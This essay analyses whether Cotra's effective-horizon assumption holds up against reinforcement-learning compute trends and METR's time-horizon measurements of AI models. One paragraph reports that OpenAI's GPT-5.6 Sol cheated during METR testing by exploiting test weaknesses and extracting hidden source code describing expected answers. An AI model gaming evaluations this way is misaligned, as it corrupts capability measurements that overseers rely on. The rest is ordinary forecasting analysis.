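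| Long agent tasks | Finishes a task, perhaps a million tokens | 2.5 days |

The million-token figure is Ord's guess for o3. The leading developers have published little about how long their training attempts last, so attempts in 2026 could be considerably longer. If horizon length is measured by delay alone, even training on mathematics problems already falls in Cotra's medium range, which begins at 1,000 subjective seconds.

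### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

For most of this period, developers used very little compute to train models on late rewards. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The first reasoning models didn't need much more compute. o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new training method rather than to a large increase in training compute.

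The most useful public figures are for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1 used 6 × 10^23 FLOP in reinforcement learning, during which it generated about 2 trillion tokens. The reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek started from.

Two other models got good results with much less reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1, took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it took less than 0.01%. Microsoft ran 90 training steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems, or about 46,000 attempts in all. Assuming roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens.

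But both models had first imitated reasoning written by stronger models, R1 in Nvidia's case and o3-mini in Microsoft's, so their low figures leave out the reinforcement learning that produced the examples. Imitation also allows several models to benefit from the compute used to train one. Once that model has learned from late rewards, others can learn much of the skill by predicting its written reasoning, with feedback at every token.

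Companies soon increased their spending on reinforcement learning. An OpenAI graph shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company's spending on reinforcement learning was still small, but that they were working to raise it to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

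In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 graphics chips. xAI used over ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, says the comparison is with Grok 3. In the announcement, xAI doesn't specify whether "scale" means FLOP or chip time. The two measures differ because a model spends much of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, equal chip time would give reinforcement learning half as many FLOP as pretraining, or a third of the total.

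OpenAI seems to have chosen reinforcement learning over a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the new post-training methods could match a model with $200 million of pretraining by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is rough and depends on the benchmark.

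Reinforcement learning may since have come to use more compute than pretraining in some models. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a second-hand account on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on Composer 1.5 than for pretraining its base model. At Scale AI, more than half of the training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These shares measure what Scale AI's customers ordered, not how many FLOP they used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published reinforcement learning's share of training compute for their leading models of 2026.

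There is some experimental evidence that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning can't make up for a weak starting model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Commercial models are many thousands of times larger, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

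Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months, as it did from o1 to o3. That pace was possible only because the starting amount was so small. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of total training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which Epoch AI estimated was growing fourfold a year.

### Why the average horizon stayed near one token

R1 wrote thousands of tokens before each reward, but Cotra's way of averaging data points gives its whole training a horizon of just over one token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, each of which counts as one data point. If R1's attempts averaged 12,000 tokens, the 2 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning add only about 170 million data points. Dividing the total of 17 trillion tokens by about 15 trillion data points gives an average horizon of 1.13 tokens, or about a quarter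 of a subjective second.

More generally, if long attempts are a tiny fraction of the data points, the average is about 1 + r tokens, where r is the ratio of reinforcement-learning tokens to pretraining tokens. If the two stages process equal numbers of tokens, the average is two tokens. Reaching 32 seconds, the midpoint of Cotra's short range, would take about 150 times as many reinforcement-learning tokens as pretraining tokens.

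By this measure, R1 falls below the bottom of the short-horizon range, and Grok 4 probably does too. They fit the anchor Cotra added in 2022 for a scaled-up language model with a little reinforcement learning. But the average only reflects how developers have used compute so far, so it can't show how many long attempts a transformative model would need.

### Actual training runs and the anchors

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest for which Epoch AI had an estimate in September 2025, and it was still the largest known in mid-2026. Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to credit Grok 4 with five years of algorithmic improvements. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses an estimate of 3, based on Epoch AI's data, and the table adds 6 as a high case.

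| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Short-horizon median is higher by | Medium-horizon median is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 2 × 10^27 | 5,400 times | 16 million times |
| 3 times | 243 times | 1 × 10^29 | 82 times | 250,000 times |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 4 × 10^30 | 2.6 times | 7,700 times |

The conversion is very uncertain. Doubling the yearly rate from 3 to 6 multiplies the five-year gain by 32, and measured rates vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Nobody can measure the rate for a transformative task, since nobody has trained a model to do one. It's also unclear whether the tenfold saving from reasoning methods belongs in the yearly gain. If an estimate already includes it, adding it separately would count it twice.

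Even the unconverted figure for Grok 4 is rough. Epoch AI based it largely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. At 15–35% of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would produce 1.3–3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the published 5 × 10^26. Grok 4's training run was also unusually large. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

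Forecasters also have to decide which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller model's total. Epoch AI's figures also leave out experiments, and Cotra's anchors cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, far more than the cost of any single run.

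For these reasons, the converted figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. At 3 times a year, an error that large would be enough to put Grok 4 above the short-horizon median but not the medium-horizon one.

No published compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026 is even as well supported as the one for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that whole companies use for research, training and serving customers, not individual models. Forum writers have made informal guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's model of June 2026. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* considers about 10^27 reasonable for Mythos and for an OpenAI model called Spud. Adjusting for six years of algorithmic gains raises 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to 9 × 10^29 if the gains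 are 3 times a year, and to 6 × 10^31 if they are 6 times a year. The short-horizon median of 10^31 is between these two figures, and the medium-horizon median is at least 500 times higher than the larger one.

Developers may therefore already have used roughly as much compute as Cotra's 2022 language-model anchor required. Scaling the short-horizon median down in proportion, from a horizon of 32 seconds to one second, gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is between the low and high estimates for Grok 4 in 2020 terms. The world economy isn't growing ten times faster, so that anchor looks a little less likely than it did. The evidence is weak, though, because half of the anchor's probability lies above its median, some of it far above.

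By themselves, these totals are weak evidence about the horizon, because a training run can fall short of an anchor when the model is small, even if its horizon is as long as the anchor assumes. If Ord's rough figure of 10^12 parameters for GPT-4 is right, Cotra's transformative model would have about 300 times as many.

### Whether the expensive part is over

One can read this history as a failure of the long-horizon argument, with models gaining most of their ability from dense prediction. Pretraining gave them enough knowledge to solve some hard problems, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. R1 then needed something like 170 million attempts, whereas Cotra's point calculation for a transformative model requires 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Some skills also spread beyond the training problems. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that models became good at working out where a photograph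 was taken, although developers had not explicitly trained them to do so.

This reading doesn't easily explain why developers changed course. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that pretraining seems to bring weaker returns than it used to, and that OpenAI probably didn't build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. Some observers blame weaker algorithms at xAI. A defender of dense prediction could say that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows. That fits the low cost of R1's reinforcement learning better than it fits Composer 1.5, if Cursor really did spend more on reinforcement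 learning than the pretraining had cost.

The opposite reading is that the training that needs the most compute is still to come, because the skills models still lack may take months to test. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and search because OpenAI trained it more on rewards that come at the end of an attempt. Those rewards came after hours or days of subjective experience at most, and the resulting models have not transformed the economy. Cotra had expected short-horizon training to make some ordinary work much more efficient, so useful chatbots and coding assistants don't contradict her argument.

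Supporters of this reading can also point to how narrowly reinforcement learning seems to generalise. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". He expects models to diverge as each company trains for the work it cares about. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies nonetheless hope that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite mistakes. The same essay estimates that, during training, models learn from data about a millionth as efficiently as a person does.

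If models mainly lacked training on late rewards, the first big increases in reinforcement learning should have produced big jumps in ability. Redwood Research had thought such jumps plausible for 2025, especially in programming. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. A supporter of the view could reply that ten times more reinforcement learning is very little if the remaining skills need a million times more. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to test, because any skill a model acquires can afterwards be classed as short-horizon. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to name in advance some work that models can't learn without training attempts lasting months.

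Neither reading explains why models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites and office software. These tasks are short (ordering something online takes a person a few minutes), and a program can easily check whether they succeeded. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that the problem is giving models enough practice. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model try to add the same feature to identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying to use the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of sites like Gmail or Slack, but this takes a lot of work. Pretraining data also includes much less good visual data than text, which somewhat supports the view that dense prediction matters most.

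Plentiful practice would also help explain why models do best at programming, even on very large tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* predicts especially strong performance on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If delayed feedback were the main obstacle, a large programming project should be harder to learn than a short online purchase. Cotra's formula has no term for how easily a model can practise, and Epoch AI warns that developers may run out of suitable problems before they run out of compute.

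The evidence so far counts most heavily against the idea that 1% or 10% of all data points must be long ones, at least for the skills that current models have. It doesn't show how many long attempts models would need to learn the skills they lack, and the total compute depends on that number as much as on the length of each attempt. A subjective month is about 12 million tokens. If a model the size of R1 needed 170 million month-long attempts, it would generate about 2 × 10^15 tokens, a thousand times as many as R1 did. At R1's compute per token, that would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. Developers would then have enough compute to train with month-long delays, if they could build the environments. If each additional skill needed its own 170 million attempts, or if success were so rare at first that most attempts taught the model nothing, the total could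 still approach Cotra's higher anchors.

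## What the measured length of AI tasks does and does not show

By 2026, the best AI models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. METR tracks this ability with a metric called the time horizon, and some writers have used METR's figures to test Cotra's assumption about effective horizons.

### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks to test AI systems. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the program file from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

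The researchers first determined how long each task takes a person. They hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and took the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts. They collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, they estimated the time themselves.

Each model then tried every task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. A program scored the attempts. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if it matched human performance.

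Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. The values of h and β are those that best fit the results. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

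Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, which are one-fifth as long. The curve of success rate against task length is symmetrical around the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so the model should succeed on 20% of five-hour tasks, which are five times as long.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. According to METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A series of short, separate jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

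### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Relation to the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | After |
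| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). At most, it would reduce GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to about 171. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

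Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, all before the correction. With the old tasks, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Changing the tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

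METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models for abilities that could speed up AI research and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

### What the figures leave uncertain

A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. At an 80% success rate, Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%. According to METR's report, as cited by forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates like 95% or 99%.

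The test set also contains few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others would take. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said many readers overstate the precision of the measurements. Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single value, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's estimate in the same direction.

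Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it exploited weaknesses in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but that removed the data for several long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest would put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

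The time a task takes also depends on who does it. The professionals METR timed were new to each task. On issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates on these issues matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratios held for other work, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to jobs that take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

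METR also chose tasks with clear instructions that a program can score. Models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, for example when they had to look for information they hadn't been given. They improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, though. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

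Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart overstates what models can do in real work, based on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

For some software work, however, METR's figures may be far too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* estimates horizons for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In March 2026, it put the 50% horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, roughly 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of only four. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. By these estimates,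 the same models' horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of work.

His estimates come partly from his own trials, in which a system of AI agents worked on very large projects after he had spent an hour or two writing guidance. On two software projects that might each take people 3 to 30 years, the system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, it made only as much progress as a person might in a few days to a little over a week. A handful of trials is weak evidence for an exact factor of 20, but the difference between the two kinds of task is large.

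### Why a long time horizon can follow from short-horizon training

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's effective horizon affects how much compute it takes to train the model. The two can differ greatly. Pretraining took nearly all of the training compute when GPT-4 was made, so by Cotra's way of averaging, its effective horizon was probably close to a single token, or about 0.2 subjective seconds. METR found that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, which is about a thousand times as long. Conversely, a small model could train on year-long episodes, using a great deal of compute, and still fail at tasks that take a person a minute.

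In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten overlooks this difference. He notes that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that the task lengths METR measures are approaching a day. He concludes that the "seconds" anchor can't be right, apparently because AI would already be transformative if second-long tasks were enough.

Under the short-horizon anchor, a transformative model can do a remote worker's whole job, including projects that last months. The anchor assumes only that developers can train it with feedback every few seconds or minutes. To show that this is impossible, developers would have to train a model of about brain size on about 6.5 × 10^14 short data points and find that it still wasn't transformative. Known training runs have probably fallen far short of this, and METR's measurements can't replace such a test.

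If anything, METR's time horizon measurements make the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because they show that models with mostly short-horizon training can do long tasks. The support is weak because the models with the longest time horizons also had reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and the time horizon began growing faster around 2024, when developers were expanding that kind of training. METR suggested, in a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, that rewards for final outcomes might explain the faster growth. METR's data can't show how much of the gain came from those rewards and how much from better pretraining.

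Alexander also doubts the "years" anchor, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into shorter parts. An AI company, for instance, could get useful work from a series of employees who each stay for less than a year. This is a good reason to think AI could be transformative without a year-long time horizon. But it is weak evidence about how much compute training would take, because Cotra's concern was that it might take months or years to tell which of two models is the better learner. An ability that takes years to train could still be useful on a two-week task.

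### How small errors limit long tasks

A model's time horizon can grow greatly from small gains in reliability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked this out for a simple case. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

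n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the chance of a mistake at each step is a small number ε, then p = 1 − ε, and ln(p) is about −ε. For a success rate s of 50%, ln(s) is about −0.69, so the model can complete about 0.69/ε steps.

| Chance of a mistake on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the longest task a model can manage ten times as long. Developers could achieve that gain by training only on single steps. The time horizon would double every seven months if the chance of a mistake at each step halved every seven months.

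Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number beside it. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half the trials. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

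If Qwen3-32B had stayed at 99% accuracy, it would have lasted 69 turns, but the models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. With more errors in the history, accuracy was lower still. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text continues the pattern of its own mistakes. Making the models larger didn't solve this problem.

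Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't become more error-prone after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four steps, while R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 by reinforcement learning, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. R1's rewards came after thousands of tokens, so its gains over V3 didn't come from next-word prediction alone. But that delay was tiny compared with the months or years in Cotra's long-horizon range.

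METR's results also conflict with the assumption that every step is equally hard. In the simple model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln(0.5) is 3.1 times ln(0.8). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. Differences between tasks would produce this pattern. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only one task in 64. It evidently failed some tasks every time because it lacked a skill or piece of knowledge they required, which greater care on each step wouldn't supply.

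Unlike the model in the formula, real models can notice and repair mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten in time, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. There is some evidence that models have improved in this way. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they read by GPT-4, it kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

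The formula is least useful when nobody can tell at the time whether a step is right. A programmer can check a calculation at once but may need months to learn that a design was a mistake. Short-horizon training can reduce mistakes that take this long to discover only by relying on people's ability to foresee them.

### Training compute and the time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to see how the time horizon changes when developers use more compute but keep the method the same. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. 100 times as much training compute therefore makes the horizon about eight times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much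 compute.

The Llama models show most directly that the time horizon can grow while the effective horizon stays the same. Meta trained all three sizes on the same body of text, so the delay before each correction was the same, but the larger models could do longer tasks. The factor of 4.6 therefore does not measure Cotra's multiplier. Under her rule, doubling the effective horizon doubles the compute needed to train a model of a given size, but in Whitfill and colleagues' data, the extra compute went into making the models larger.

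The evidence from Whitfill and his co-authors has several weaknesses. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does. Horizon growth also levelled off somewhat at the highest compute. They suspect this was because Meta trained its largest Llama model on no more text than the smaller ones. Correcting for this made a straight line fit better, but some levelling off remained. If the slowdown lasts, long horizons would need more compute than the power law implies. Results from these two families also can't show what the large-scale reinforcement learning of later models adds.

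For forecasting, they extended the power law with a model of algorithmic progress. They assumed that this progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so automated researchers couldn't speed it up without more chips. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. By the same method, they estimated that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to the factor of 3 in the earlier comparison with Grok 4. Their confidence interval is very wide, from about 2 to 37.

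Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest why the time horizon might follow a power law in compute. As training compute grows, a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of compute. If its chance of a mistake on each step falls at the same rate, the formula from Sinha and colleagues implies that the time horizon grows as a power of compute. But by their calculation, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, so doubling the horizon should also take about 90 times as much, not 4.6 times. The explanation may be right about the shape of the curve, but for the horizon to double with only 4.6 times the compute, mistakes on real tasks must fall much faster than prediction error, or models must get better at repairing them.

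### What models do with extra time

AI Futures Project bases a better argument for long-horizon training on METR's experiments. People can usually do better on a hard task by spending more time on it, whereas a model's score levels off once the task is beyond its horizon. AI Futures Project compares this with Claude's attempts to play the video game Pokémon, in which it spent hours in areas that people finish in minutes, forgot where it was and repeated what it had already done. On this view, people have general skills for long projects, such as remembering, planning and dividing the work into smaller goals, and models have only some of them.

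AI Futures Project attributes the difference to the way developers train models. It roughly guesses that 90% of training is next-token prediction, 9% is simple coding problems or short essays, and 1% is everything else. People grow up practising things that take weeks or years, and also have the advantages Cotra described, an evolved brain and more efficient learning. Developers can't make up for this simply by adding more practice, because a model that needed to play a billion ten-hour video games would have to play for ten billion hours.

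This is evidence that models lacked something that people have, but it doesn't show that only long training tasks could supply it. The comparison with people is also less clear at long durations. By METR's formal definition, its human testers had a time horizon of only about an hour, because many gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. AI Futures Project reasonably attributes this to people's unwillingness to spend months on an artificial task for limited pay.

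The Redwood trials suggest that models also keep gaining from extra time when they can check their own work. An agent can write tests for its program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. With good enough error recovery, there would be no upper limit on the length of such tasks an agent could complete. AI Futures Project expects each further doubling of task length to require fewer new skills, because someone who can manage a one-year project has already learned most of what a longer one requires.

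Models do better on tasks that are easy to check, both because developers can train them on such tasks more easily and because they can correct themselves while they work. The Redwood essay separates these effects by considering tasks that developers can score during training but a model can't check for itself. Its author judges that models do much worse on these than on tasks they can check themselves, and only a little worse still on tasks that nobody can check easily. If he is right, the lack of feedback during the work limits models more than the lack of rewards in training does.

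He found that the agents' main remaining weakness was poor judgement about which ideas were good and when a result was good enough. In his view, judgement improves mostly through pretraining, or through reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and transfers poorly between fields. He estimates that pretraining progresses two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Judgement could therefore keep improving through pretraining on next-word prediction, without long-horizon training, but more slowly than the time horizon on METR's tasks has grown.

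## How much the assumption moved the forecast dates

A longer effective horizon increases the computation needed for training. How far this pushes back the forecast date depends on the probability Cotra gave to long horizons and on how fast the amount of computation developers can afford grows.

### The weights and the dates they gave

The table lists Cotra's anchors from the cheapest to the most expensive.

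| Anchor | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | 10% | 100% |

Cotra first estimated a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be. She then gave a total of 35% to the three anchors that require the least compute and 30% to the medium-horizon anchor. Subtracting these from the 80% left 15% for the long-horizon anchor, so that figure changes if any of the other three does. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third, in which case a transformative model would probably need more compute than the long-horizon anchor allows.

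She had also ruled out compute totals that companies could already have afforded. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, which she accounted for when setting the weights. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

With these weights, the forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the chance by 2050 at about 46%. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls rounding the median to about 2050 and giving roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

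### From orders of magnitude to years

The medians for the short and long anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. If the effective compute a developer can afford grows g-fold each year, closing that gap takes 7 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Short to medium | Medium to long | Short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 8.7 years | 8.9 years | 17.6 years |
| 3.6-fold | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
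| 10.7-fold | 3.4 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |

The first row follows from Cotra's trends. Cheaper chips multiply the available compute by about 1.3 a year, rising budgets by 1.4 and better algorithms by 1.3, for a combined rate of roughly 2.5. The other two rates are from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6 and the actual growth at 10.7.

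All three rows assume steady growth, but Cotra's model caps spending. At her rate, the largest training run would cost about $360 billion in 2042, close to the cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. After that, compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, only through cheaper chips, better algorithms and economic growth. Getting from the medium anchor's median to the long one's would then take about 14 years instead of 9. Her limits on hardware and algorithms would widen the gap further.

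A forecaster using Cotra's growth rates in 2020 would have expected transformative AI around two decades earlier if certain of short horizons than if certain of long ones.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* lists seven reasons for the earlier dates, roughly in order of importance. The first three involve the horizon length, but she didn't say how many years each reason accounted for.

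She put the lower bar for transformative AI first, since automating AI research might be enough. If the field needed ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, and suddenly got AI developers that made progress ten times faster, it would need only one. This change lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length, because she expected a model that automates one field to be smaller than one that automates them all, and thought AI development was unusually well suited to short-horizon training.

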